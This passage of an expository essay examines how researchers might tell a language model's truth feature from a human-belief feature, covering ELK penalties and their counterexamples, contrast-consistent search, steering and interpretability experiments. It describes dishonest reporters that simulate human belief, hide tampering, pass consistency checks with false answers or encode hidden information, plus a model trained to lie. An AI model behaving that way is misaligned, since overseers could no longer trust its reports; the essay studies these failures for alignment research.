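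One of her examples is the sixty-year dispute over whether the continents move. Mobilists, who thought they move, could explain why distant continents have similar fossils and rock formations, but they lacked a plausible mechanism. Fixists, who thought the continents had always been where they are now, made progress on specialist problems. Mobilism also cohered with studies at the time of magnetism in old rocks, and fixism with several other geological theories of the time, so counting virtues would not have settled the dispute.

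A scientist would have to weigh the virtues against each other, and Tulodziecki doubts that anyone can do this without being arbitrary. Suppose one theory scores 9 for scope and 4 for simplicity, and its rival scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, the first theory wins by 13 to 12. If simplicity counts double, the second wins by 19 to 17. The scores themselves are also doubtful, because how well a theory explains something depends partly on what other explanations are available. Even an implausible theory such as "Everything is caused by fairies" has some simplicity and unifying power.

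Tulodziecki thinks that virtues sometimes break a tie for good reasons and sometimes don't break it, and that only a study of the particular case can show which. It depends on whether the virtue helps scientists achieve a goal they have at the time.

By that standard, conservatism, one of the virtues on Quine's list, is unsuitable for choosing a truth probe. It favours hypotheses that agree with what people already accept. A human-belief probe by definition matches what informed people believe, so conservatism would favour it over a truth probe whenever the two differ. Sterkenburg recounts a similar objection by the philosopher Helen Longino, that preferring consistency with accepted theories helps preserve their blind spots.

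### Five penalties for the human simulator

A regulariser, or penalty added in training, turns a virtue into a number. Instead of minimising the loss $L(R)$ alone, training minimises

$$L(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R)$$

where $\Omega(R)$ measures something undesirable about the reporter $R$, such as its complexity, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. If two reporters have exactly the same loss, the one with the smaller penalty wins however small $\lambda$ is. The five penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered correspond loosely to theoretical virtues:

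| Penalty on | Related virtue | Why the direct translator should do better |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simplicity | It needs to define human concepts, but not how people reason with them |
| Computation time | Economy | It looks up conclusions that the predictor has already reached |
| Reliance on late-computed variables | Explanatory depth | It can read the theft itself without waiting for the predicted video |
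| Working with many predictors | Refutability | It fails if a predictor stores its concepts differently |
| Inconsistency across inputs | Coherence | It reports hidden tampering as well as obvious tampering |

Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each penalty. They rejected a penalty if they could find one possible way for it to fail, as they did with the proposals for better data.

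### Counting simplicity in bits

The complexity penalty has a natural Bayesian form. Write each hypothesis as a string of zeros and ones, and let $\ell$ be the length of its shortest description. If every extra bit halves the prior probability, a hypothesis has a prior proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. The prior odds between truth and belief are then

$$\frac{P(\text{reads } T)}{P(\text{reads } H)} = \frac{2^{-\ell_T}}{2^{-\ell_H}} = 2^{\,\ell_H - \ell_T} = 2^{k}$$

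where $k$ is now the number of bits by which the truth reading is shorter. An advantage of 10 bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and labels on which the readings agree leave those odds unchanged.

Suppose the vault's predictor has 1,024 variables, and people think about the vault using 50 concepts, each matching one variable. Naming one variable out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the direct translator needs 500 bits. The human simulator has to encode how people reason. If that takes 40 bits for each concept, plus 20 bits to locate the two halves of the video, it needs 2,020 bits. The direct translator is therefore 1,520 bits shorter, and the prior odds in its favour are $2^{1520}$ to 1.

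Now suppose the predictor tracks about a trillion ($2^{40}$) variables that describe atoms. No single variable stands for "diamond" or "robber", and explaining how to recover each concept takes 100 bits. The direct translator needs 5,000 bits. The human simulator needs 2,080 bits, only 60 more than before, to locate the video among so many variables. The human simulator is now shorter by 2,920 bits.

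In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, the human simulator's complexity depends almost entirely on the human model, while the direct translator's can keep growing as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. They imagined adding layers between the predictor's concepts and ours, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields. Training a separate reporter for each question would help for a while. In the example with atoms, a translator for one concept needs 100 bits, while a simulator may still need the whole human model to answer. But if the concept took 3,000 bits to translate, the simulator would again be shorter than the translator.

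The odds in these examples are far too extreme to take literally. Changing one assumption about how the predictor stores concepts moves them from near certainty that the probe tracks truth to near certainty that it tracks human belief, and nobody knows which assumption is right for a real model.

Mistaken labels can also cancel an advantage in simplicity. If each probe reads its feature correctly 98% of the time, each mistaken label that matches human belief favours the belief probe over the truth probe by a factor of 49, or 5.6 bits. A hundred such labels favour the belief probe by about 560 bits, so the truth probe's description would have to be shorter by more than that to stay ahead.

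The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Norton objects in *Simplicity as a Surrogate* that a preference for short descriptions can guide us only after we have fixed how to describe things. For example, a probe that reads one of 4,096 activations has a very short description. If we rotate the axes used to record the activations, the same probe may need all 4,096 weights, even though its answers haven't changed.

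The usual penalty on large weights avoids this problem because rotation doesn't affect it, but it measures how widely a feature separates the statements, not how simple the feature is. Suppose true and false statements lie 4 units apart along one direction, while believed and disbelieved statements lie 2 units apart along another. To separate its two groups by the same amount, the truth probe needs a weight half as large as the belief probe does, so its squared penalty is a quarter as big. If belief were more widely separated, the penalty would favour belief. This penalty therefore selects the more prominent feature, which was Alice's opinion in the experiment on film reviews.

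### Is truth the simplest thing to read?

Christiano's reply to Burns's plan was more optimistic than the vault report might suggest. He wrote that if a model represents truth linearly, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the report's cheating strategies, and extracting the model's beliefs should be relatively easy. An honest probe only has to add up some activations, whereas a human simulator has to compute what would convince people.

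He was less sure that truth would stay so simple once models understand things that people don't. A feature that tracks whether ordinary claims are true obviously helps a language model predict what people write next. It is less clear why the model would store the answers to questions beyond human knowledge in the same convenient form. Christiano still thought there was a better than even chance that it would, at least for some time past human level. Burns put the probability at about 75 to 80%, partly because he thought that changes to prompts or training could lead the model to do so.

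Christiano's argument works well against a probe that would have to simulate people, but it is much weaker against a human-belief feature that the model has already computed. If truth and informed belief are each a single direction in the activations, they take about the same number of bits to describe, so $k$ is roughly zero and the tie remains. Christiano expected stricter consistency checks to rule out the other truth-like features easily.

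### Speed, timing and the choice of predictor

A penalty on computation time can favor the direct translator, because the predictor has already computed what happens in the vault and the translator can reuse that work. The human simulator has to reason through the human model again. But if the training scenes are easy, this reasoning may take little computation, and the amount does not grow with the predictor. A translator that has to read many of $10^{13}$ variables could then be slower. Scenes that require harder reasoning might reverse this, provided that they aren't too hard for both reporters, as an encrypted message would be. Christiano and colleagues thought a clever choice of training scenes might still make this penalty work.

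For linear probes, a time penalty has nothing to act on. Each probe multiplies 4,096 activations by 4,096 weights, whichever feature it reads.

The penalty on late-computed variables counts all the computation needed to produce the variables a reporter uses. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens, but the human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip on camera.

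However, a careful robber could first tamper with the camera so that no one will ever notice, and decide afterwards whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is then settled before what happens to the diamond. A reporter that stops as soon as it has computed either what people will believe or what is true will classify the diamond as safe. Similarly, a language model may need fewer layers to recall what experts believe than to work out that they are wrong, so a preference for early layers could favour the human-belief probe.

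As a fourth penalty, Christiano and colleagues suggested the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter works well. A direct translator is tailored to one predictor. It might test whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in another predictor. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that stores those in the same way. If the simulator works well with $2^{30}$ predictors and the translator with $2^{5}$, the translator's penalty is 25 bits smaller.

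Scope and refutability conflict here. Scientists usually value theories that apply widely, but this penalty treats wide application as a sign that the reporter isn't reading the predictor. A bad reporter can also evade the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. It has little to memorise if the predictor is easy to describe. A huge simulation of atoms, for example, might be easy to describe because every atom obeys the same few laws.

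### More penalties from a prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and gave $274,000 to the best of them, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples listed so far. The center then found new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

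One winning idea was to require a reporter's answers to change gradually. A robber might try to raise a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then in half a second, and keep halving the time. The tenth attempt takes about 2 milliseconds and happens between two frames. The theft is almost the same as in the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". Penalising sudden switches should therefore favour the direct translator.

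Deciding which situations are close together is difficult. If researchers compare the predictor's activations, two very different situations may look alike. For example, a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences might represent a safe diamond and a stolen one with sentences that differ only by the word "not". The direct translator would then have to change its answer suddenly and would incur the penalty.

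Another proposal rewarded a reporter for answers that helped a second AI with tasks such as guessing the predictor's activations. The direct translator should do well because its answers carry real information. But a dishonest reporter could encode information in its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. A third proposal compressed the predictor's state before the reporter saw it, in the hope of discarding whatever the reporter would need to imitate people. But an efficient compression may keep a plausible human picture of the scene and discard everything that people would not understand.

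These counterexamples show that no penalty is guaranteed to work, but not how often each would fail. Some need unlikely conditions, such as a reporter that can easily pass coded messages. A researcher who only wants better odds might still use a penalty.

### What contrast consistency allows

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses coherence to choose a probe. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem showed that any yes-or-no property of questions can satisfy its two penalties perfectly. Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of chosen answers, there is another probe that gives all the chosen answers and has the same loss. It replaces each of the original probe's two probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever the original's answer differs from the chosen one.

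For example, a probe that assigns 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.1 to the "No" text becomes one that assigns 0.1 and 0.9. The probabilities still add up to one, and the smaller is still 0.1, so neither penalty changes. (Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 would become 0.1 and 0.8, and the original confidence penalty would fall from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues removed this bias towards low probabilities before proving the theorem.) Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and probes that give different sets can all have the same loss.

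The theorem doesn't show which of these probes training will find, so they tested CCS and two methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most, and k-means sorts activations into clusters. In the simplest experiment, they ended each film review prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means mostly detected the random word instead, and many of the CCS probes detected it perfectly.

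Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, but the wording of an ordinary prompt mattered too. On questions that invite common misconceptions, they compared a plain prompt with two longer ones. One described a careful Professor Smith who avoids popular myths and included an instruction to interpret questions literally. The other kept the instruction but left out the professor. Both longer prompts improved accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but the effect on other models was less consistent. Choosing the most accurate prompt requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

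CCS and PCA also gave similar answers. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of questions. The observed agreement was higher than such calculations predicted in every case. Since PCA doesn't use consistency, the consistency penalty probably had little effect on CCS's answers.

Some results were better for these methods. When Alice's wrong answers about companies were only implied, PCA and k-means still classified the companies accurately. An instruction-tuned model followed her stated opinion as clearly as the other models did only when the prompt repeated it several times. The experiments also used older models and prompts with inserted distractions, so they don't show how often a method would find informed belief in ordinary text.

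### Why stricter logic still permits informed belief

A researcher could require more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Bao and colleagues' negation test was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) puts a premise before a statement and measures how the probability the probe assigns to the statement changes when the premise supports or contradicts it. If the premise is "Every vial in this rack contains the drug", the probability that a particular vial in the rack contains the drug should rise.

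These tests can rule out a probe whose outputs are logically inconsistent, but not one that tracks a coherent set of false beliefs. If the beliefs of well-informed people are coherent, they describe a possible world, and the laws of logic hold in it. A probe that classifies statements by whether they are true in that world will therefore pass every test of negation, "and", "or" and "if". With 20 independent yes-or-no facts, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, logically coherent possible worlds, and only one of them is actual.

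Probabilities don't change this. If people are 70% confident in one possible world and 30% in another, their probabilities obey all the rules of probability, even if they assign zero probability to the actual world.

Christiano and colleagues gave a more general version of this argument for their fifth penalty, on inconsistency across inputs. Two scenes might be almost identical except that people can see the tampering in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that scene, which would look suspicious. A more sophisticated reporter could learn to give false answers that pass every consistency check people know how to apply. They reasoned that some such strategy probably always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. They were less sure that a reporter could find the strategy without much computation, and thought some check might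 still make honest reporting easier.

Coherence is most useful for telling a truth probe from a human-belief probe when the beliefs are those of people who haven't thought carefully. Someone may believe that a bridge is safe, that all safe bridges have had an inspection this year, and that this one hasn't. Informed people are likely to notice the conflict and change their minds. A real truth feature may also be slightly incoherent, because it tracks the model's own imperfect estimates. If a truth probe passes 90% of logical tests and an informed-belief probe passes 85%, each pass raises the odds that a probe tracks truth rather than informed belief by a factor of only 1.06.

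Farquhar and colleagues expected this problem to last, because adding more logical relations should eliminate random words like "Banana" but not a well-informed person's view of the world.

### Can a penalty earn trust from its record?

Tulodziecki thinks virtues can help scientists reach their goals in seeking knowledge without being a guide to truth, and she leaves the question of when they help to the history of science. Someone choosing a truth probe needs a guide to truth, and researchers can test directly whether a penalty provides one. In models where they know both the truth feature and a belief feature, such as the quirky models, they can apply the penalty and count how often it selects truth.

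Suppose a penalty selects the truth probe in 18 of 20 such models. If the researcher began with no idea of its success rate, a standard estimate of the chance that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{18 + 1}{20 + 2} \approx 86\%$$

This assumes the next model is like the first 20. If there is only a 50% chance of that, and the penalty is no better than a coin toss otherwise, the estimate falls to $0.5 \times 86\% + 0.5 \times 50\%$, or 68%.

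A researcher who tries many penalties may also find one that looks better than it is, just as one of many rival probes may match the labels by chance. The researcher should therefore test the chosen penalty on models that weren't used to choose it.

A more serious difficulty is that the record leaves another tie. The researchers knew the correct answers for every test model, so a penalty that selects truth would have the same record as one that selects the beliefs of the best-informed people. The test models show that a penalty selects truth over the beliefs of people who know less than the researchers, but it is an extrapolation to say that it also selects truth over the researchers' own mistaken beliefs.

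That extrapolation is more reasonable if the penalty works for a reason that should also apply to the new model. For instance, if the penalty selects the truth probe because the model uses truth more widely than any group's beliefs, the researcher can ask whether a more capable model would still do so.

The Alignment Research Center described how such a reason could stop applying. One prize-winning proposal trained a sequence of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, hoping that an honest reporter would need only small changes at each step. But a predictor might start predicting in a completely new way. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, it might first calculate each cell and later track gliders, patterns that move across the grid. A translator for cells doesn't work for gliders, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be easier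 than learning to translate it. The new method might also have very little influence on the predictions at first, so the penalty's record could look perfect while the reporter was already learning to imitate people.

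## Using evidence from inside the model

Labels test a probe's answers, and a penalty tests for some general merit such as simplicity, but neither shows what the language model does with the feature the probe reads. Anyone who has the model's weights can record its activations at every layer, change some of them partway through, and let the rest of the computation run. Two probes that agree on every labelled question may read features that appear at different layers or affect the model's later output differently. Such differences could favour one probe, much as Laudan and Leplin thought evidence could support a theory without being one of its consequences.

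### Decoding a fact and using it

Three findings about a model are easy to confuse. A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. The model uses the property if changing those activations changes what the model does next. It uses the property as its own estimate of the truth if the change affects whatever should depend on the fact, such as its plans and bets, and not just its predictions of what people think.

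A high score on labelled statements shows only that something is decodable. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) points out that researchers label statements by what people know, which may not match what the model has learned. A researcher can use a map to label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but the name Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data. A probe trained on many such labels may partly learn how the researchers labelled the statements.

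In Jayabahu's game, the probe trained on both ally and rival rounds recovered the secret bit perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations of the Gemma model that had learned to lie made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu also tested a model that had been instructed to lie but not trained to. When the bit was 1, pushing along this direction at layer 32 kept the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%. Pushing along the ally probe's direction, which predicted the truth less accurately there, moved the share between 16% and 93%.

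The model trained to lie had to use the bit somewhere, because it gave rivals the opposite of the bit every time. It may have done so before the layers that Jayabahu changed, leaving a copy that no longer affected the answer. So if pushing on a feature doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

### Pushing activations along a direction

Changing activations in this way is called steering. The researcher picks a direction $\mathbf{w}$ and a strength $\alpha$, and replaces the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer with

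$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}$$

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the early work on truth. In 2023, Li and colleagues compared three directions for making a model's answers more truthful. The difference between the average activations for true and false examples worked much better than the weights of a logistic-regression probe or a CCS probe. Marks and Tegmark later found the same on unfamiliar kinds of input. They asked the model to classify statements and measured how far a push moved false statements towards the treatment that true ones normally get:

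$$\text{NIE} = \frac{d_{\text{pushed}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $d$ is the model's probability for the answer "true" minus its probability for "false", and NIE stands for normalised indirect effect. If $d$ averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a push that raises the average for false statements to 0.1 has an NIE of 0.5.

A small example shows why weights that are good for reading truth can be poor for steering. Let one activation be $2t + n$, where $t$ is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and $n$ is variation due to the topic. Let another activation be just $n$. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the topic, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But truth affects only the first activation, and pushing along $(1, -1)$ also changes the second, as if the topic had changed. The difference between the average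 activations for true and false statements is $(2, 0)$, which matches the effect of truth on the activations.

Steering a model strongly in any direction can disrupt it and change its answers. To account for this, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares steering along a probe's direction with steering along random directions perpendicular to it. If the probe's direction flips 60% of answers and random directions flip 50%, most of the effect is probably disruption.

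Recent steering results for truth directions are modest. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) separated a general truth direction, which works for facts, logic, fiction and several kinds of lying, from directions that each work in one domain. They then used these directions to steer an eight-billion-parameter model on 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised the log odds of the right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log odds by 0.07, which worsens the odds by about 7%.

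This is a problem for anyone who wants a truth probe, because they would choose a direction that works across domains. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may find the general direction by adding up specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. They also think the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Even the specific directions mostly made the model more confident when it was already right, and did little when it initially favoured the wrong answer.

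### Finding where each candidate appears

A researcher can also train a probe at every layer to see where each reading becomes available. In several of Jayabahu's models, probes trained on ally rounds ranked the rival rounds backwards only at later layers. At some earlier layers, they ranked the rival rounds perfectly. The same labels therefore gave a truth reading early in the network and a prescribed-answer reading late, as you would expect if the model retrieves the bit before computing which answer to give.

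The order in which features appear can't settle whether a probe reads truth or informed belief, for the same reason that a penalty on late-computed variables can't.

Swapping activations between two runs gives more information than reading them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) used pairs of stories that differed in whether a character's belief was true. The experimenters copied activations from one story into the other and checked whether the model's answer about the character's belief changed to match. Copying activations only at the question worked in later layers, after the model had fetched the relevant information from the story. Copying them at both the question and the sentence about what the character saw worked at every layer.

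The same method could test a truth probe. One text might describe experts who have read a disproof, and another might describe the same experts before they read it. The model would know about the disproof in both. Copying the model's representation of what the experts know from one text to the other should change its prediction of their opinion. If this also changes the probe's output, the probe is probably detecting their belief.

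### Choices that depend on the fact

To show that a feature is the model's own estimate, a researcher needs a task that depends on the fact rather than on people's opinion of it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses short passages that give an object's real colour and a different colour that a character believes it has. The experimenters then ask the model about one or the other. Every answer is a colour, so they can use the same intervention and measurement for both questions.

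According to the paper, belief and reality share a slot in the model and differ in how the model routes information through it. If models treat expert opinion the same way, truth and human belief may not be separate features. A probe on the shared slot would then detect truth or belief, depending on which one the text had brought into the slot.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied choices with money at stake. They trained copies of one model on documents that differed in the motives they attributed to people who use AI. One set described users as mostly helping others, and another described users as mostly exploiting others. Before this training, they had fitted a truth direction, which they left fixed. After training, each copy's activations for the claims in its own documents were further towards "true" along this direction than its activations for the competing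 claims.

The copies' choices changed too. In a game where a player can send money to someone who may return some of it, the copy trained on exploitative users sent \$0.08 out of \$10 to a person with a record of returning little, but \$7.19 to a random device with the same record.

This fits the idea that the direction tracks what the model acts on, but training changed the activations and the choices together, and nobody altered the direction to see whether the choices would change. The documents also presented the motives as established findings, so a probe for informed people's beliefs should have shifted too. The choices also didn't simply follow the forecasts. When the other player was an AI user with a generous record, two of the copies expected similar returns of about \$15, but one sent \$3.70 and the other about \$8.60.

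### A test on open conjectures

Open problems in mathematics would allow a more direct test, because even the best-informed people don't know the answers. A researcher could collect 200 conjectures on which probes A and B disagree and give the model two tasks for each. In the search task, the model has 100 hours of computing to look for either a proof or a counterexample, and it scores only if it finds one. In the survey task, it predicts whether most specialists think the conjecture is true. Nobody has to know which conjectures are true, because the researcher only checks which of the model's choices change.

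The next step is to use unlabelled statements to find a direction for each probe. The probes agree on all the labelled statements, so averages over those would give both probes the same direction. For probe A, the researcher compares statements that A classifies as true with statements that it classifies as false, keeping B's classification the same. They then do this for B, keeping A's classification the same.

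The wording has to vary as well. Jayabahu made the same push in every round, so the results could not distinguish use of the bit from a bias towards one answer. The question should therefore be whether to look for a proof in half the search prompts, and whether to look for a counterexample in the other half. If pushing A towards "true" raises the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 80% on the first wording and lowers it to 20% on the second, the push has made the model more likely to choose looking for a proof. If the share rises to 80% on both, the push has only made the model more likely to answer "yes".

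| Pushing A changes | Pushing B changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | Survey only | A tracks the model's own estimate and B tracks informed belief |
| Search and survey | Survey only | A tracks the model's own estimate, and the model expects specialists to agree with it |
| Neither | Search and survey | The model relies on specialists' opinion, and A is decodable but unused |
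| Neither | Neither | The model uses neither feature, or the pushes were badly placed |

Suppose the first result has a 60% chance if A tracks truth and B tracks informed belief, and a 10% chance if it is the other way round. Seeing that result then multiplies the odds that A is the one tracking truth by 6, so a researcher who started with odds of 1 to 3 ends with odds of 2 to 1.

However, the third result would be ambiguous, because a sensible model might defer to specialists on conjectures that it can't settle. The researcher would need conjectures on which the model had reached a different view from the specialists.

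### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful intervention may have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the possible explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Among several ways to compute XOR, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could instead check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. These methods always give the same output but have different intermediate steps.

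The researchers listed every part of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85. They then looked for consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates, and found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per part. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if they responded to every intervention as the algorithm predicted. The researchers found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

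Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. With the first approach, no network had exactly one explanation, and preferring simpler explanations did not single one out. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which is mildly encouraging for language models. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do those layers' job.

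Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also suggest that a researcher might accept any explanation that makes it possible to predict and control the network's behaviour. That would be enough for someone who only wants to steer a model, but it isn't enough for a truth probe, because two explanations could both fit every intervention so far and still give different answers to questions that nobody can check.

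The conjecture test has this weakness because probe A might track either the model's estimate of whether a conjecture is true or what the person who set the task would accept as a success. Under either explanation, pushing A should change the search. Telling the model that this person will wrongly reject any counterexample should separate the two explanations, but someone could then propose a third.

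Interventions can also mislead by putting a network into an unnatural state. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether some interventions activate "dormant pathways" that the network does not normally use. Making only small changes to activations, or using activations copied from real text, reduces this risk.

### Confidence signals that come apart

The conjecture test also assumes that the model has a single estimate for a probe to read. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested a similar assumption about confidence. He asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, 200 trivia questions, replied to each answer, and measured four signals before and after the reply. The first two were the confidence the model stated when asked and the average likelihood of the words in its answer. The third was the output of a probe that he had trained to predict whether the model's first answers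 were correct and then frozen. The fourth, P(True), was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

| Reply from the user | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and suggests a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

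When the user gave the correct answer, the model's accuracy rose to 84.5%, but its stated confidence fell. The probe's score rose by 0.64 on wrong answers that changed to correct ones. It also rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong after the user just asked again, so the probe seems to have followed whichever answer the model settled on. After the user suggested a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for predicting correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while that of P(True) stayed at about 0.86.

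Tran found some support for this in Llama-3-8B, but the pattern did not hold on new questions for four other models. He changed no activations, so the results don't establish that the probe's feature causes the model to keep an answer. They do show that a probe can predict correctness well at first and then track something else as a conversation continues. In the conjecture test, the model's search choices might likewise depend on one signal and its stated answers on another. A researcher should repeat the test with several kinds of choice before calling any feature the model's own estimate.

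### How far researchers trust these tools

Large laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text had worked better. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

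Lindsey also gives a reason to keep improving such tools. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. This ability may make the conjecture test more useful, because a model that works out an answer internally is more likely to have that answer in its activations when a probe reads them.

Internal evidence can therefore decide between two particular probes if changing one feature alters choices that depend on the fact and changing the other alters only predictions of opinion. Any adequate explanation of the model has to account for that result. There may still be rival explanations of what the feature stands for, and the interventions can't decide between those that predict the same results. The researcher is still better off than with labels alone, because each new explanation has to fit the results of all the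 interventions so far, and many new explanations suggest another experiment that could count against them.
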